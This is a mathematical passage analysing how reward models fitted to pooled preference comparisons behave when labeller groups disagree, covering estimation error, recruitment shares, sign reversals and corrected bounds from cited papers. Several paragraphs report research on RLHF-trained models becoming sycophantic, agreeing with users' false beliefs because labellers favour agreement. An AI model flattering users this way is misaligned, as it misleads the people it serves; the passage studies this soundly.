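One parameter can always match one pooled probability, so the 80/20 example doesn't show this effect. Suppose instead that half the comparisons have Δψ = 1 and the other half have Δψ = 3. The pooled probabilities are then 0.639 and 0.772. Matching the first would require θ = 0.569, and matching the second would require θ = 0.406. The fitted value is θ̄ = 0.427, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Here H = 0.885 and J = 0.910, so the sandwich standard error is 1.078/√n, about 1.4% larger than the 1.063/√n given by the usual formula.

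Ostrovskii and Bach express the same effect as a change in the number of features. The average excess loss on the pool becomes d_eff/(2n), where d_eff is the trace of H⁻¹J. For a correct model, d_eff equals the number of features, d. In the example with a single feature, it is 1.03. It can be much larger when the pooled reward implies a choice probability near 0 or 1 for pairs on which people disagree, because the curvature is small and the pulls are large for those pairs.

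These formulas describe the limit of large n. For a misspecified logistic fit, Ostrovskii and Bach prove that they give the right order of error once n is large compared with d_eff times d, times a factor for curvature. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, though under an extra assumption they need only a nearly linear number. Chardon and colleagues improve on this when the predictors satisfy certain regularity conditions. Let B now be the length of θ̄ after rescaling the features to unit variance, or e if that is larger. Up to logarithmic factors in B, a sample of Bd + B² log(1/δ) comparisons is enough for

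L̄(θ̂) − L̄(θ̄) ≤ C (d + B log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Comparing this with their result for a correct model, one finds that misspecification multiplies only the terms with δ in them. The typical error is still of order d/n. They show that the extra factor B is unavoidable in general, even with Gaussian predictors.

Chardon and colleagues' regularity conditions require the predictors to have light tails and to be spread out enough in one- and two-dimensional projections. When each feature is a coin flip, the result depends heavily on the direction of θ̄. Feature differences taken from a language model may not satisfy the conditions, so the rate in n is more trustworthy than the constants.

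Differences between groups therefore don't make the error shrink much more slowly, as long as every comparison comes from a new person, and they can even make it shrink faster. In the 80/20 example, the standard error is 2.08/√n with both groups and 2.26/√n with either group alone. Mixing the groups brings the overall choices closer to 50/50, which makes the estimate of the log-odds more precise.

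### More comparisons or more people

Developers rarely use a new person for every comparison. Suppose N people, drawn at random from the population, give m comparisons each, so that n = Nm. A person from the minority judges all m comparisons by the minority's taste. Those comparisons shift θ̂ in the same direction, so the cancellation the proof relied on happens more between people than between comparisons.

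The average pull of one member of group g is the slope of that group's own loss at the pooled optimum, ∇L_g(θ̄). Let

J_B = Σ_g w_g ∇L_g(θ̄) ∇L_g(θ̄)ᵀ

If the choices of each person are otherwise independent, the variance of θ̂ becomes

Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ [J_B/N + (J − J_B)/(Nm)] H⁻¹

The first term is the between-person part, and m doesn't appear in it. It is zero only if every group's loss has zero gradient at θ̄, which for this loss means that θ̄ is optimal for every group. If the whole population shared one θ*, a developer could buy all the comparisons from a single person without increasing the estimation error, because only heterogeneity makes repeated comparisons less useful than comparisons from new people.

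In the 80/20 example, the slopes are −0.092 for the majority and +0.370 for the minority. The average of their squares, weighted by group size, is J_B = 0.034, about 15% of J = 0.231. With 100 people giving 100 comparisons each, the standard error is 0.082. The formula that treats all 10,000 comparisons as independent gives 0.021, about a quarter of the correct value.

| People (N) | Comparisons each (m) | Total | Standard error of θ̂ |
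|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.082 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.025 |

The 10,000 comparisons from 100 people give about as much precision as 640 comparisons that each come from a different person. Collecting another 990,000 from the same 100 people raises that figure only to about 675, and the standard error can't fall below 0.080. The row with 40 people matches the size of InstructGPT's contractor workforce. If OpenAI had picked those contractors at random from an 80/20 population, the standard error could not have fallen below 0.127, however many comparisons they made.

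The floor on the standard error is higher when each person answers more consistently. Suppose 64% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Each person's other 99 answers then repeat the first and add no information. With 100 people, the standard error is 0.208, the same as with one comparison per person.

This floor comes from the particular set of people recruited, so unlike heterogeneity bias, it shrinks as 1/√N when the developer recruits more people. The two are easy to confuse because θ̂ settles on a value other than θ̄ as m grows, and more comparisons from the same people do not correct it.

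Recruiting and training a new person costs money too, which is a reason to ask each one for more than a single comparison. If taking on a person costs as much as k comparisons, then for a fixed budget the variance is smallest at

m = √(k (J − J_B)/J_B)

for a reward with one feature. In the example, with k = 100, the best m is about 24. Stronger disagreement between groups lowers it.

Rankings create a similar dependence on a smaller scale, because the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses can't contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues analyse the InstructGPT practice of splitting rankings into pairs and fitting them as if they were independent. The estimate still converges, but its variance has the sandwich form even though their model is correct and everybody shares θ*. In their results, n is the number of rankings, so the 36 comparisons count as one observation. Using the likelihood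 of the whole ranking instead gives a smaller variance in large samples.

### Sampling error in the group shares

In the 80/20 example, the between-person part of the error arises because a random sample of 100 people rarely contains exactly 80 from the majority. The standard deviation of the majority's share in the sample is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four people. With 76 members of the majority, the fit converges to 0.490 as m grows, and with 84 it converges to 0.650. Each limit is about 0.08 from the target, 0.569, and this distance is the floor found above.

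Let w_g now stand for the share that the recruitment process delivers in the long run, and ŵ_g for the share in the actual dataset. Write θ̄(ŵ) for the pooled optimum at the shares that happened to occur. The estimation error then splits once more:

θ̂ − θ̄ = [θ̂ − θ̄(ŵ)] + [θ̄(ŵ) − θ̄]

More comparisons of any kind reduce the first bracket. The second depends on who was in the sample, and to a first approximation it equals

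−H⁻¹ Σ_g (ŵ_g − w_g) ∇L_g(θ̄)

An error in a group's share matters more when the pooled fit θ̄ matches that group's preferences poorly. If θ̄ already fits the group well, the error has almost no effect.

A developer who knows the groups in advance can remove the second bracket by recruiting 80 people from the majority and 20 from the minority. With 100 comparisons each, the standard error drops from 0.082 to 0.019, slightly less than with 10,000 separate people chosen at random. The gain is this large only because all members of a group are identical in this example. If people also differ within groups, fixing the shares removes only the part of the floor that comes from differences between groups.

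The deviations from 80/20 discussed so far are due to chance. They are as likely to favour one group as the other, and they shrink as people are added. A recruitment process can also produce the wrong shares however many people it recruits. Suppose the majority group makes up 80% of the population that will use the model but 90% of recruits, because its members are easier to reach. The fit then converges to 0.776 instead of 0.569. With very many comparisons from each person, increasing the number of people from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error around 0.776 from 0.064 to 0.0064, but it does not reduce the shift of 0.207.

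Unequal workloads have the same effect, because w_g is a share of comparisons, not of people. If recruitment matches the population but each minority member does twice as many comparisons as each other participant, the minority supplies a third of the data and the fit converges to 0.311.

Under the definitions used here, such a shift changes the heterogeneity bias, not the estimation error, because θ̄ is the optimum for whatever mix the process supplies. Recruiting 90% from the majority shrinks the majority's bias from −0.431 to −0.224 and raises the minority's from 1.569 to 1.776. A second batch from the same process repeats the shift, and the added data makes the wrong value look more certain.

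If the developer knows each group's share of the population and each labeler's group, weighting corrects this, provided the sample includes every group. In the 90/10 sample, each minority comparison would count double and each majority comparison 0.89 times. Weighting reduces precision only slightly here. With the group labels known, the standard error is about 2.03/√n, still a little below the 2.08/√n for separate people chosen at random without labels.

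## Where the pooled optimum lies and why more data does not move it

Weighting moves the pooled optimum θ̄, but collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people does not. The equation that determines θ̄ shows why, and which groups end up close to θ̄ or far from it.

### The condition at the optimum

The pooled loss L̄(θ) is smooth and convex, so θ̄ is the point where its slope is zero:

Σ_g w_g ∇L_g(θ̄) = 0

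Each gradient ∇L_g is an average over all the comparisons that members of group g might make, and each w_g is a long-run share, so neither depends on the sample size n. A larger sample brings the gradient of L(θ), which developers can compute, closer to the gradient of L̄(θ), but it does not change L̄(θ). To move θ̄, a developer has to change the shares, the pairs that people compare, the features or the loss function.

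For the log-loss, group g's gradient is

∇L_g(θ) = E[(σ(θ·Δψ) − p_g) Δψ]

and the condition becomes

E[σ(θ̄·Δψ) Δψ] = E[p̄ Δψ]

which is how *The Sign Estimator* writes it. The right-hand side depends on what people choose and the left-hand side on what θ̄ predicts. Suppose one of the features is length, and people choose responses that are on average 40 words longer than the ones they reject. The pooled reward then also predicts an average difference of 40 words. One group might like much longer answers and another slightly shorter ones, but the condition constrains only the average.

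Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same idealisation to explain why trained models tend to agree with users' false beliefs. They define a population-optimal reward from the choice probabilities rather than from a sample, and trace its bias to the labellers' preferences. If labellers favour agreement, doubling the number of labels gives a more precise estimate of that preference but does not remove the bias.

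When is a group's heterogeneity bias zero? If θ̄ = θ_g, group g's own gradient vanishes at θ̄, and the condition reduces to

Σ_{h≠g} w_h ∇L_h(θ_g) = 0

For group g to have no bias, the other groups' gradients must cancel at θ_g. With two groups, there is only one other gradient, so either the groups share an optimum or both have a non-zero bias. With three groups, the gradients can cancel even if the optima differ. Suppose the optima are −1, 0 and +1 on a single feature, everyone judges the same pairs, and the two outer groups have equal shares. The outer groups' gradients at 0 are equal and opposite, so the pooled optimum is 0 and the middle group has no bias, however small its share.

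Because θ̄ is a single vector, if any two groups have different optima, at least one of them has a non-zero bias. Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, covered in the next section, that uses the total-variation distance between the groups' choices.

### An average weighted by share and curvature

To find roughly where θ̄ lies, expand each group's loss to second order around its own optimum. The slope at θ_g is zero, so near θ_g

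∇L_g(θ) ≈ H_g (θ − θ_g), where H_g = E[σ′(θ_g·Δψ) Δψ Δψᵀ]

Here σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is the variance of a choice whose probability is σ(t). Substituting this into the condition gives

θ̄ ≈ (Σ_g w_g H_g)⁻¹ Σ_g w_g H_g θ_g

The pooled optimum is therefore roughly an average of the group optima, each weighted by the group's share times its curvature. A group's curvature is high if its choices are uncertain or if the responses it compares differ a lot in their features. In the 80/20 example, both groups have a curvature of 0.197, so the formula gives the average weighted by share alone, which is 0.6. The exact optimum is 0.569.

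With several features the weights are matrices, so a group can strongly influence the coefficient on one feature and have almost no influence on another. For example, if a group compares only responses of equal length, its loss has no curvature in the direction of length, and the other groups alone determine the length coefficient. The matrix-weighted average can also fall outside the region between the group optima.

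### When the pooled reward has the wrong sign

In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, most people mildly prefer one of two responses and the rest strongly prefer the other. Let 70% have θ = +1 and 30% have θ = −5, with Δψ = 1. The mean of the two parameters is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

The first group chooses the first response 73.1% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time, so

p̄ = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

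and θ̄ = log(0.514/0.486) = +0.055. The population-average reward favours the second response, while the pooled reward slightly favours the first.

The reversal happens because a comparison records which response someone chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. If a group already rejects a response 99.3% of the time, rejecting it every time would lower the pooled probability only slightly. If the minority's parameter goes from −5 to −500, the mean falls to −149.3, but θ̄ falls only to +0.047. With the minority at −5, the pooled reward favours the first response once the majority's share exceeds 68%, but the mean favours it only above 83%, so the two give opposite rankings between those shares.

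The second-order formula fails badly here. At θ = −5 the minority's choices are almost certain and the curvature is only 0.007, so the formula gives θ̄ ≈ +0.91. It does not account for the curvature rising to almost 0.25 between −5 and θ̄. Replacing each H_g with the average curvature between θ_g and θ̄ makes the formula exact. The averages are 0.230 for the majority and 0.100 for the minority, so the minority's effective weight is 16% instead of 30%.

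The target of −0.8 assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone, so whether it is the right target is a separate question. Moving from +0.055 to −0.8 would reduce the minority's bias from 5.055 to 4.2 and raise the majority's from 0.945 to 1.8.

### Gaussian feature differences

For one distribution of pairs, an exact result replaces the approximation. Proposition 1 of *The Sign Estimator* assumes that Δψ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and that everybody's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which for such a vector with covariance matrix S and any smooth function f states that E[f(Δψ) Δψ] = S E[∇f(Δψ)]. Taking f(Δψ) = σ(θ·Δψ) gives

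E[σ(θ·Δψ) Δψ] = E[σ′(θ·Δψ)] S θ

Apply this to both sides of the condition for θ̄ and cancel S. With v_g = E[σ′(θ_g·Δψ)] and v̄ = E[σ′(θ̄·Δψ)], the result is

v̄ θ̄ = Σ_g w_g v_g θ_g

θ̄ therefore points in the same direction as an average of the θ_g with weights w_g v_g, where v_g is the average variance of a group member's choices. The same holds for individuals, so people whose choices are nearly certain have a small v and count for less than their share.

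For Gaussian features with unit covariance, v_g falls like 0.4/‖θ_g‖ as θ_g grows, because even people with very strong preferences see some pairs that nearly tie. The product v_g θ_g therefore levels off. *The Sign Estimator* claims that this product tends to zero, so that the most certain people drop out altogether, but this is incorrect for Gaussian features.

| Length of θ_g | Average choice variance v_g | Pull on θ̄, v_g‖θ_g‖ |
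|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.376 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.397 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.399 |

A person with θ = −5 thus pulls 1.8 times as hard as a person with θ = +1, compared with five times as hard in the mean. That reduction is still large enough to cause the reversal. With 70% at +1 and 30% at −5, the majority's pull is 0.7 × 0.207 = 0.145, the minority's is 0.3 × 0.376 = 0.113, and θ̄ is about +0.13. Even if the minority were completely certain, its pull would be only 0.120, still less than the majority's.

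With two features, the discount also changes which features matter. *The Sign Estimator* considers two equally common types of people, with parameters (2, −1) and (0, 1). Their mean is (1, 0), so the population-average reward ignores the second feature. The first type has the longer vector and makes more certain choices (v = 0.141, against 0.207 for the second), so its effective weight is 41% instead of 50%. The pooled optimum therefore points 13 degrees away from the mean, and its weight on the second feature is almost a quarter of its weight on the first.

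### Groups that differ only in consistency

Heterogeneity is mildest when people differ only in how consistently they choose. Their parameters share a direction u and differ only in length, so θ_g = s_g u with s_g > 0. By Proposition 1, θ̄ is a positive multiple of u, so the pooled reward ranks every pair correctly for everyone, and the bias affects only the size of the reward differences.

Suppose half the people have reward vectors of length 1 and half have vectors of length 5, again with Gaussian features and unit covariance. The pooled optimum has length 1.8, below the mean of 3. It overstates the strength of the first half's preferences and understates the strength of the second half's. In later policy training, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty strength β by that constant. A developer could therefore adjust β to correct the scale for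 either half, but not for both at once.

The guarantee about direction depends on how the pairs are distributed. Suppose half the people have θ = (1, 2) and half have θ = (3, 6), and every pair of responses differs by one unit in a single feature, with each feature equally common. Overall, people choose the better response 84.2% of the time when the first feature differs and 93.9% of the time when the second does, so θ̄ = (1.67, 2.74). The second weight is twice the first in both groups, but only 1.64 times the first in θ̄.

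A new response that gains 1.8 units on the first feature and loses one on the second has a reward difference of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 for the first half and −0.6 for the second, so both halves tend to reject it. The pooled reward difference, however, is +0.27. A single reward can therefore reverse a ranking that both halves share, even with unlimited data, if the training pairs did not include comparisons of this kind.

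### Disagreement and misfit in the pooled loss

The KL divergence makes it possible to separate two reasons why the pooled reward predicts a group poorly. For a single pair, let q be the probability that some predictor gives to y₁. The divergence of q from group g's true probability is

KL(p_g‖q) = p_g log(p_g/q) + (1 − p_g) log((1 − p_g)/(1 − q))

Write log(p_g/q) as log(p_g/p̄) + log(p̄/q), and do the same for the second logarithm. The terms with p̄/q are the same for every group, so averaging over groups replaces p_g in front of them with p̄:

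Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖q) = Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

The first sum on the right measures how far the groups are from their average. It does not involve q, so no predictor that ignores group membership can reduce it. The last term measures how far the predictor is from that average. For the pooled reward, q is σ(θ̄·Δψ), and this term is positive when one Bradley-Terry reward cannot represent the mixture of groups.

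Chakraborty and colleagues take nearly the same steps in their Lemma 3, though one entropy term in the printed result has the wrong sign. They assume the misfit at the optimum is zero, which is right only if a single reward can represent p̄ on every pair.

In the 80/20 example, the misfit is zero, and the first sum is the heterogeneity part of the pooled loss found earlier, 0.072 nats per comparison (nats are the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Group labels could reduce the loss by at most this amount, since it equals the mutual information between a person's group and their choice.

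Estimation error adds about 1/(2n) on average, which is already as small as the disagreement at seven comparisons.

Adding the entropy of the groups' choices, the constant part of the log-loss, to the identity above gives the full pooled loss. If every group follows a Bradley-Terry model, it has four parts:

L̄(θ̂) = label noise + disagreement + misfit + estimation

More comparisons reduce estimation error. A larger network or better features can reduce the error from the reward model's poor fit, and only information about who is judging can reduce the error from disagreement between groups.

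Misfit can be much smaller than disagreement. In the earlier variant of the 80/20 example with two kinds of pair (Δψ = 1 and Δψ = 3), no single θ matches both pooled probabilities, but misfit averages only 0.0014 nats, while disagreement averages 0.209 nats, about 150 times as much. Replacing the linear reward with one flexible enough to fit both pooled probabilities would gain almost nothing for either group.

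### Why a mixture of Bradley-Terry groups is generally not Bradley-Terry

With two responses to a prompt, there is one reward difference to fit and one preference probability to match. With three responses there are three pairs but only two independent differences, and with k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k − 1 independent differences. In a Bradley-Terry model, these differences also determine the probabilities for the remaining pairs, because the log-odds of a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c.

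Each group satisfies this rule by assumption, but the pooled probabilities generally do not, because pooling averages the groups' probabilities and log-odds are nonlinear in probability.

Let responses a, b and c have feature values 2, 1 and 0, and keep the 80/20 population with θ = ±1. The pool prefers a to b, and b to c, with probability 0.639. Log-odds add under a single Bradley-Terry model, so the log-odds for a over c would have to be 2 × 0.5694 = 1.139, a probability of 0.757. The actual probability is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728. No choice of rewards for a, b and c reproduces all three probabilities, even though each group follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

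Pooled preferences can also be cyclic. This happens with three equal groups whose rankings are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. In the pooled data, a is preferred to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 0.527. No single reward function can represent all three preferences, and by symmetry the pooled optimum gives a, b and c the same reward. The misfit is only about 0.0015 nats because 0.527 is close to one half, but the pooled reward does not represent the direction of any majority preference.

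A similar failure can affect broader judgements about what labelers want. Shapira and colleagues construct a table of choice probabilities among four responses, a to d, two of which agree with a user's false belief and two of which correct it. In the table, a is chosen over c 41.4% of the time and c over d 5.6% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that matched those two rates would predict that a is chosen over d 4% of the time, but the table has 12.6%. The agreeing responses have an average log-odds advantage of 0.316 over the correcting ones, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward scores them 0.066 lower on average. The table isn't a mixture of particular groups, but it shows that a reward fitted to unlimited data can still get the sign of an average preference wrong when the choices do not fit the model.

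Some mixtures do satisfy the rule. If two equal groups have exactly opposite rewards, every pooled probability is one half, so a constant reward fits with zero misfit even though the groups disagree as much as two such groups can.

### A compromise option that the pooled fit can find

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue for separate rewards with an example in which two equal groups have opposite favourites and a third option suits both. For some ε between 0 and 1, their rewards are:

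| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

When ε is small, C is nearly everyone's favourite. Zhong and colleagues claim that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three options, so that the fitted reward is the same for all of them. The resulting policy picks at random and earns an average reward below 2/3, while a policy built on separate rewards could always recommend C and earn 1 − ε. (The paper names B as the option to recommend, evidently a slip.)

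The claim is right if people always choose the option with the higher reward. Group 1 then always takes A over C, group 2 always takes C over A, and every pair splits evenly. But the paper goes on to assume the Bradley-Terry model, and under that model the pool prefers C to A with probability

½ σ(−ε) + ½ σ(1 − ε)

This is about 0.62 when ε is close to zero and 0.59 when ε = 0.1. The same formula applies to C against B, and A and B tie. The pooled reward for C is up to 0.47 higher than for A or B, close to the true average advantage of up to 0.5. C has the highest pooled reward exactly when ε < 0.5, which is also when it has the highest average reward.

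This is possible because choices vary randomly. Members of group 1 are almost indifferent between A and C and split nearly evenly, while members of group 2 clearly prefer C and choose it 73% of the time, so the choice frequencies carry some information about the strength of preferences. If all the rewards were 100 times as large, with ε = 0.1, group 1 would almost never choose C over A, and the pooled choices would again be tied to within 0.01 of a percentage point. The example therefore counts against pooling only if people are decisive even about small differences in reward.

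The heterogeneity bias remains in both versions. Group 1 values A one unit more than B, group 2 values B one unit more than A, and the pooled reward gives A and B the same value.

### Groups that send different prompts

So far the groups have mostly judged the same pairs. If they send different prompts, the condition Σ_g w_g ∇L_g(θ̄) = 0 still holds, but each group's gradient is averaged over the pairs that group compares, so groups with equal shares can have unequal influence on θ̄.

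Suppose two equal groups have θ = +1 and θ = −1, but the first group compares responses that differ by one unit and the second compares responses that differ by two. The second group's loss has about twice the curvature, because curvature grows with the square of Δψ, and the pooled optimum is −0.45 instead of 0. In this way, a group that asks open-ended questions, where a model's answers vary a lot in length, could influence the weight on length more than an equally large group that asks for short facts.

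The bias can also be smaller when the groups send different prompts. Suppose the reward has separate weights for legal questions and for recipes, and that lawyers ask only legal questions and cooks ask only for recipes. Each group's gradient can then be zero separately, so the pooled reward fits both groups on their own prompts without group labels. But a cook who later asks a legal question will still get an answer that reflects the lawyers' preferences.

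The prompt usually gives only weak evidence about which group made the comparison. In the 80/20 population, suppose half the prompts come from a topic on which the majority group makes 95% of the comparisons, and the other half from a topic on which it makes 65%. For a reward that can treat the topics separately, the disagreement is 0.022 nats on the first topic and 0.101 on the second. The average is 0.062, down from 0.072 when the prompt carries no information about the group, so even a fairly strong association between group and topic removes only about a seventh of the disagreement.

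Low disagreement isn't always a good sign. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that reward models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts, because a person with a false belief both expresses it in the prompt and prefers answers that confirm it. If they are right, people with opposite beliefs could share one reward with little heterogeneity bias, because a reward for agreeing with the belief in the prompt would predict both groups' choices.

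## How large the bias must be and what it costs a group

When two groups have different optima, θ̄ must differ from at least one of them. In Lemma 1, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of that difference, and in Theorem 1 they argue that a policy trained on the pooled reward must therefore serve some group badly. The lemma holds after a small correction, and a better constant makes it eight times stronger. The theorem is false as printed, but an exact formula can replace it.

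### A lower bound on the heterogeneity bias

Total-variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For one pair of responses, the distance between groups g and h is simply TV(g, h) = |p_g − p_h|, and with several pairs we can average this over them. Suppose that every group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that no feature vector ψ is longer than D. Pick some other group j as a reference point and let

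ε = TV(g, j) − max_{k≠g} TV(k, j)

This is positive when g is further from j than any other group is. Lemma 1 then gives

‖θ̄ − θ_g‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_g)/(4D)

With only two groups, j is the other group and ε is the distance between them. Chakraborty and colleagues call g the minority because its preferences are the most distinctive, so a minority in their sense can still supply most of the comparisons.

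The proof starts from the fact that choice probabilities can't change much unless the parameter does. For a linear reward with bounded features there is a constant K, the Lipschitz constant, such that

|σ(θ·Δψ) − σ(θ′·Δψ)| ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair. Chakraborty and colleagues use K = 4D. Write TV(g, θ̄) for the distance between group g's choice probabilities and the ones θ̄ predicts. Then ‖θ̄ − θ_g‖ is at least TV(g, θ̄)/K, and it remains to show that θ̄ predicts the group's choices badly.

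The triangle inequality, which needs no assumptions, gives

TV(g, θ̄) ≥ TV(g, j) − TV(j, θ̄)

To limit the last term, the proof uses convexity: the distance from j to a mixture is at most the average distance from j to the mixture's components. If the predictions of θ̄ are the mixture Σ_k w_k p_k, this means

TV(j, θ̄) ≤ Σ_k w_k TV(k, j)

One of the terms in the sum is group g's own, w_g TV(g, j). Moving it next to TV(g, j) leaves

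TV(g, θ̄) ≥ (1 − w_g) TV(g, j) − Σ_{k≠g} w_k TV(k, j)

The remaining shares add up to 1 − w_g, so replacing each remaining distance with the largest of them gives (1 − w_g)ε. Dividing by K completes the proof.

The group share has a modest effect on the bound. When a group shrinks from half the pool to almost nothing, 1 − w_g only doubles. In the example with θ = ±1, the true bias also doubles, from 1 to 2.

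### A constant eight times smaller

The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds 1/4, and Δψ is at most 2D long. The Lipschitz constant can therefore be D/2. Chakraborty and colleagues arrive at 4D because they bound σ − σ² by σ + σ², which can be as large as 2. With D/2 in place of 4D, the lemma becomes

‖θ̄ − θ_g‖ ≥ 2ε(1 − w_g)/D

In the 80/20 example, if response A has the feature value +1/2 and response B has −1/2, then D = 1/2 and ε = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462.

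| Group | Bound as published | Bound with D/2 | True size of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 0.046 | 0.370 | 0.431 |
| Minority (20%) | 0.185 | 1.479 | 1.569 |

The published bound is true but accounts for only about an eighth of the minority's bias. The sharper one accounts for 94% of it.

The result still depends on how one codes the features. Coding A as 1 and B as 0 changes nobody's choices, but it doubles D and halves the bound. Using a quarter of the longest Δψ as the Lipschitz constant avoids this dependence.

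Strong preferences also loosen the bound. Neither ε nor 1 − w_g can exceed 1, so the sharper bound can't exceed 2/D, which is 4 here. With θ = ±5 instead of ±1, the minority's bias is 6.36, but the bound is only 3.16. Both groups' choices are then nearly certain, so changing θ further barely changes the probabilities.

### When θ̄ cannot reproduce the mixture

The convexity step assumes that θ̄ predicts the mixture of the groups' probabilities exactly, which one Bradley-Terry reward usually can't do because log-odds are nonlinear in probability. The repair is to let m be the total-variation distance between the mixture and the predictions of θ̄, and to carry it through the triangle inequality:

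‖θ̄ − θ_g‖ ≥ [(1 − w_g)ε − m]/K

Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total-variation distance by KL divergence, gives m ≤ √(misfit/2), where the misfit is the KL term from the pooled loss.

In the variant of the 80/20 example where half the pairs have Δψ = 1 and half have Δψ = 3, the average misfit is 0.0014 nats and m is 0.022. The false assumption barely matters here, since repairing the sharper bound for the minority only lowers it from 0.73 to 0.70. The repaired bound is below the true bias of 1.43 mostly because the Lipschitz constant reflects only the pairs with the largest Δψ. Using the average |Δψ| instead is valid because TV is also an average over the pairs, and it raises the repaired bound to 1.05.

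With three or more groups, the lemma has a more serious weakness, which is that its bound can be zero even when every group has a bias. In the earlier example with cyclic rankings (a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b), every group is equally far from each of the others, so ε = 0 for any g and j. The bound is therefore zero, although each group's bias has length 1.41.

The weakness comes from measuring distances through j. The group's distance from the mixture is directly

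TV(g, p̄) = (1 − w_g) TV(g, p₋g)

where p₋g is the average choice probability of everybody outside g, weighted by share. This can replace (1 − w_g)ε in the repaired bound, and it is never smaller. For the three cyclic groups it gives a bound of 0.69 instead of zero.

### The correction to an earlier proof

An earlier version of Lemma 1 made a stronger claim, which in the notation used here is

‖θ̄ − θ_g‖ ≥ (1/2D) Σ_k w_k TV(g, k)

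for every group g. Chakraborty and colleagues later thanked Rui Yang and Han Zhao for pointing out a bug in the proof. The old proof wrote total-variation distance without absolute values, and the distance from a group to the mixture then came out equal to the average distance from that group to all the others. With the absolute values restored, the average is only an upper limit on the distance, so it can't support a lower bound.

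In the earlier example with optima at −1, 0 and +1, the middle group has no bias, so the claim itself was wrong, not only its proof. With three equal groups, a single pair and D = 1/2, the old formula would give the middle group a bias of at least 0.154. The current lemma gives a negative lower bound, which is true but uninformative, and the version with p₋g gives exactly zero.

With only two groups, a group's differences from the others cannot cancel out, and the old formula holds if θ̄ can reproduce the mixture. The error therefore did not affect the paper's two-group experiments. It does affect the general conclusion, because a group can differ from every other group and still get the reward function it wants if the others differ from it in opposite directions.

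### From a biased reward to a worse policy

Theorem 1 concerns the policy that developers train against the pooled reward. Let π̄ be the optimal policy for θ̄ and π_g the optimal policy for θ_g, with the same starting model and β. Group g's score for a policy, J_g(π), is the usual training objective computed with the group's own reward, r_g. The alignment gap, J_g(π_g) − J_g(π̄), is how much of this score the group loses when the policy is trained on the pooled reward instead of r_g.

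The argument goes backwards from the gap to the reward. Because the KL penalty makes the objective curved, a policy that differs from the optimum must score lower by at least a multiple of the squared distance between them. If no response has a probability below some c > 0, the logarithm of a probability changes at most L_π = 1/c times as fast as the probability, so a large difference in log π implies a difference in π. The closed form of the optimal policy turns log π into reward divided by β. Finally, Lemma 1 supplies a minimum for the difference in reward parameters. Each of these steps contains a slip in the published proof:

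| Step | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the objective | 1 | β |
| From π to log π | divide by L_π | divide by L_π² |
| From log π to reward | difference in reward, over β | the same, minus a constant for each prompt |
| Inserting Lemma 1 | ε(1 − w_g) | ε²(1 − w_g)² |

The theorem is false without the missing square. When two groups are nearly alike, halving the difference between them halves ε but divides the true gap by four, so a lower bound proportional to ε exceeds the gap once the difference is small enough. For example, with an 80/20 mix, θ = ±0.001, β = 1 and a uniform starting model, the published lower bound for the minority is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the true gap is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

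The missing constant, log Z(x) in the closed form, causes a different failure. For example, Zhu and colleagues' parameters (5, 2) and (−100, 2) produce identical policies, so the true gap between them is zero, but the published chain of inequalities gives a large gap because the parameters differ. Fixing the level of the reward on each prompt by convention would remove the problem.

With the first three corrections, the reasoning gives

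J_g(π_g) − J_g(π̄) ≥ ‖r_θ̄ − r_θg − c₀‖²/(2βL_π²)

for a single prompt, where c₀ is the average difference in reward over the responses. This is true but very weak when β is small. In the 80/20 example with a uniform starting model, it guarantees the minority a loss of at least 0.045 at β = 1 and about 1 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.1. The true losses are 0.30 and 0.99. The bound collapses because a small β makes some responses extremely improbable, which makes L_π enormous.

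### The exact gap

There is no need for a bound, because the loss has an exact expression. Solving the closed form of the optimal policy for the reward gives

r_g(x, y) = β log(π_g(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z_g(x)

where Z_g(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities in π_g add up to 1. Substitute this into J_g(π). The two terms with π_ref cancel, and for any policy π

J_g(π) = E[β log Z_g(x)] − β E[KL(π(· | x)‖π_g(· | x))]

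The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π = π_g. So

J_g(π_g) − J_g(π̄) = β E[KL(π̄(· | x)‖π_g(· | x))]

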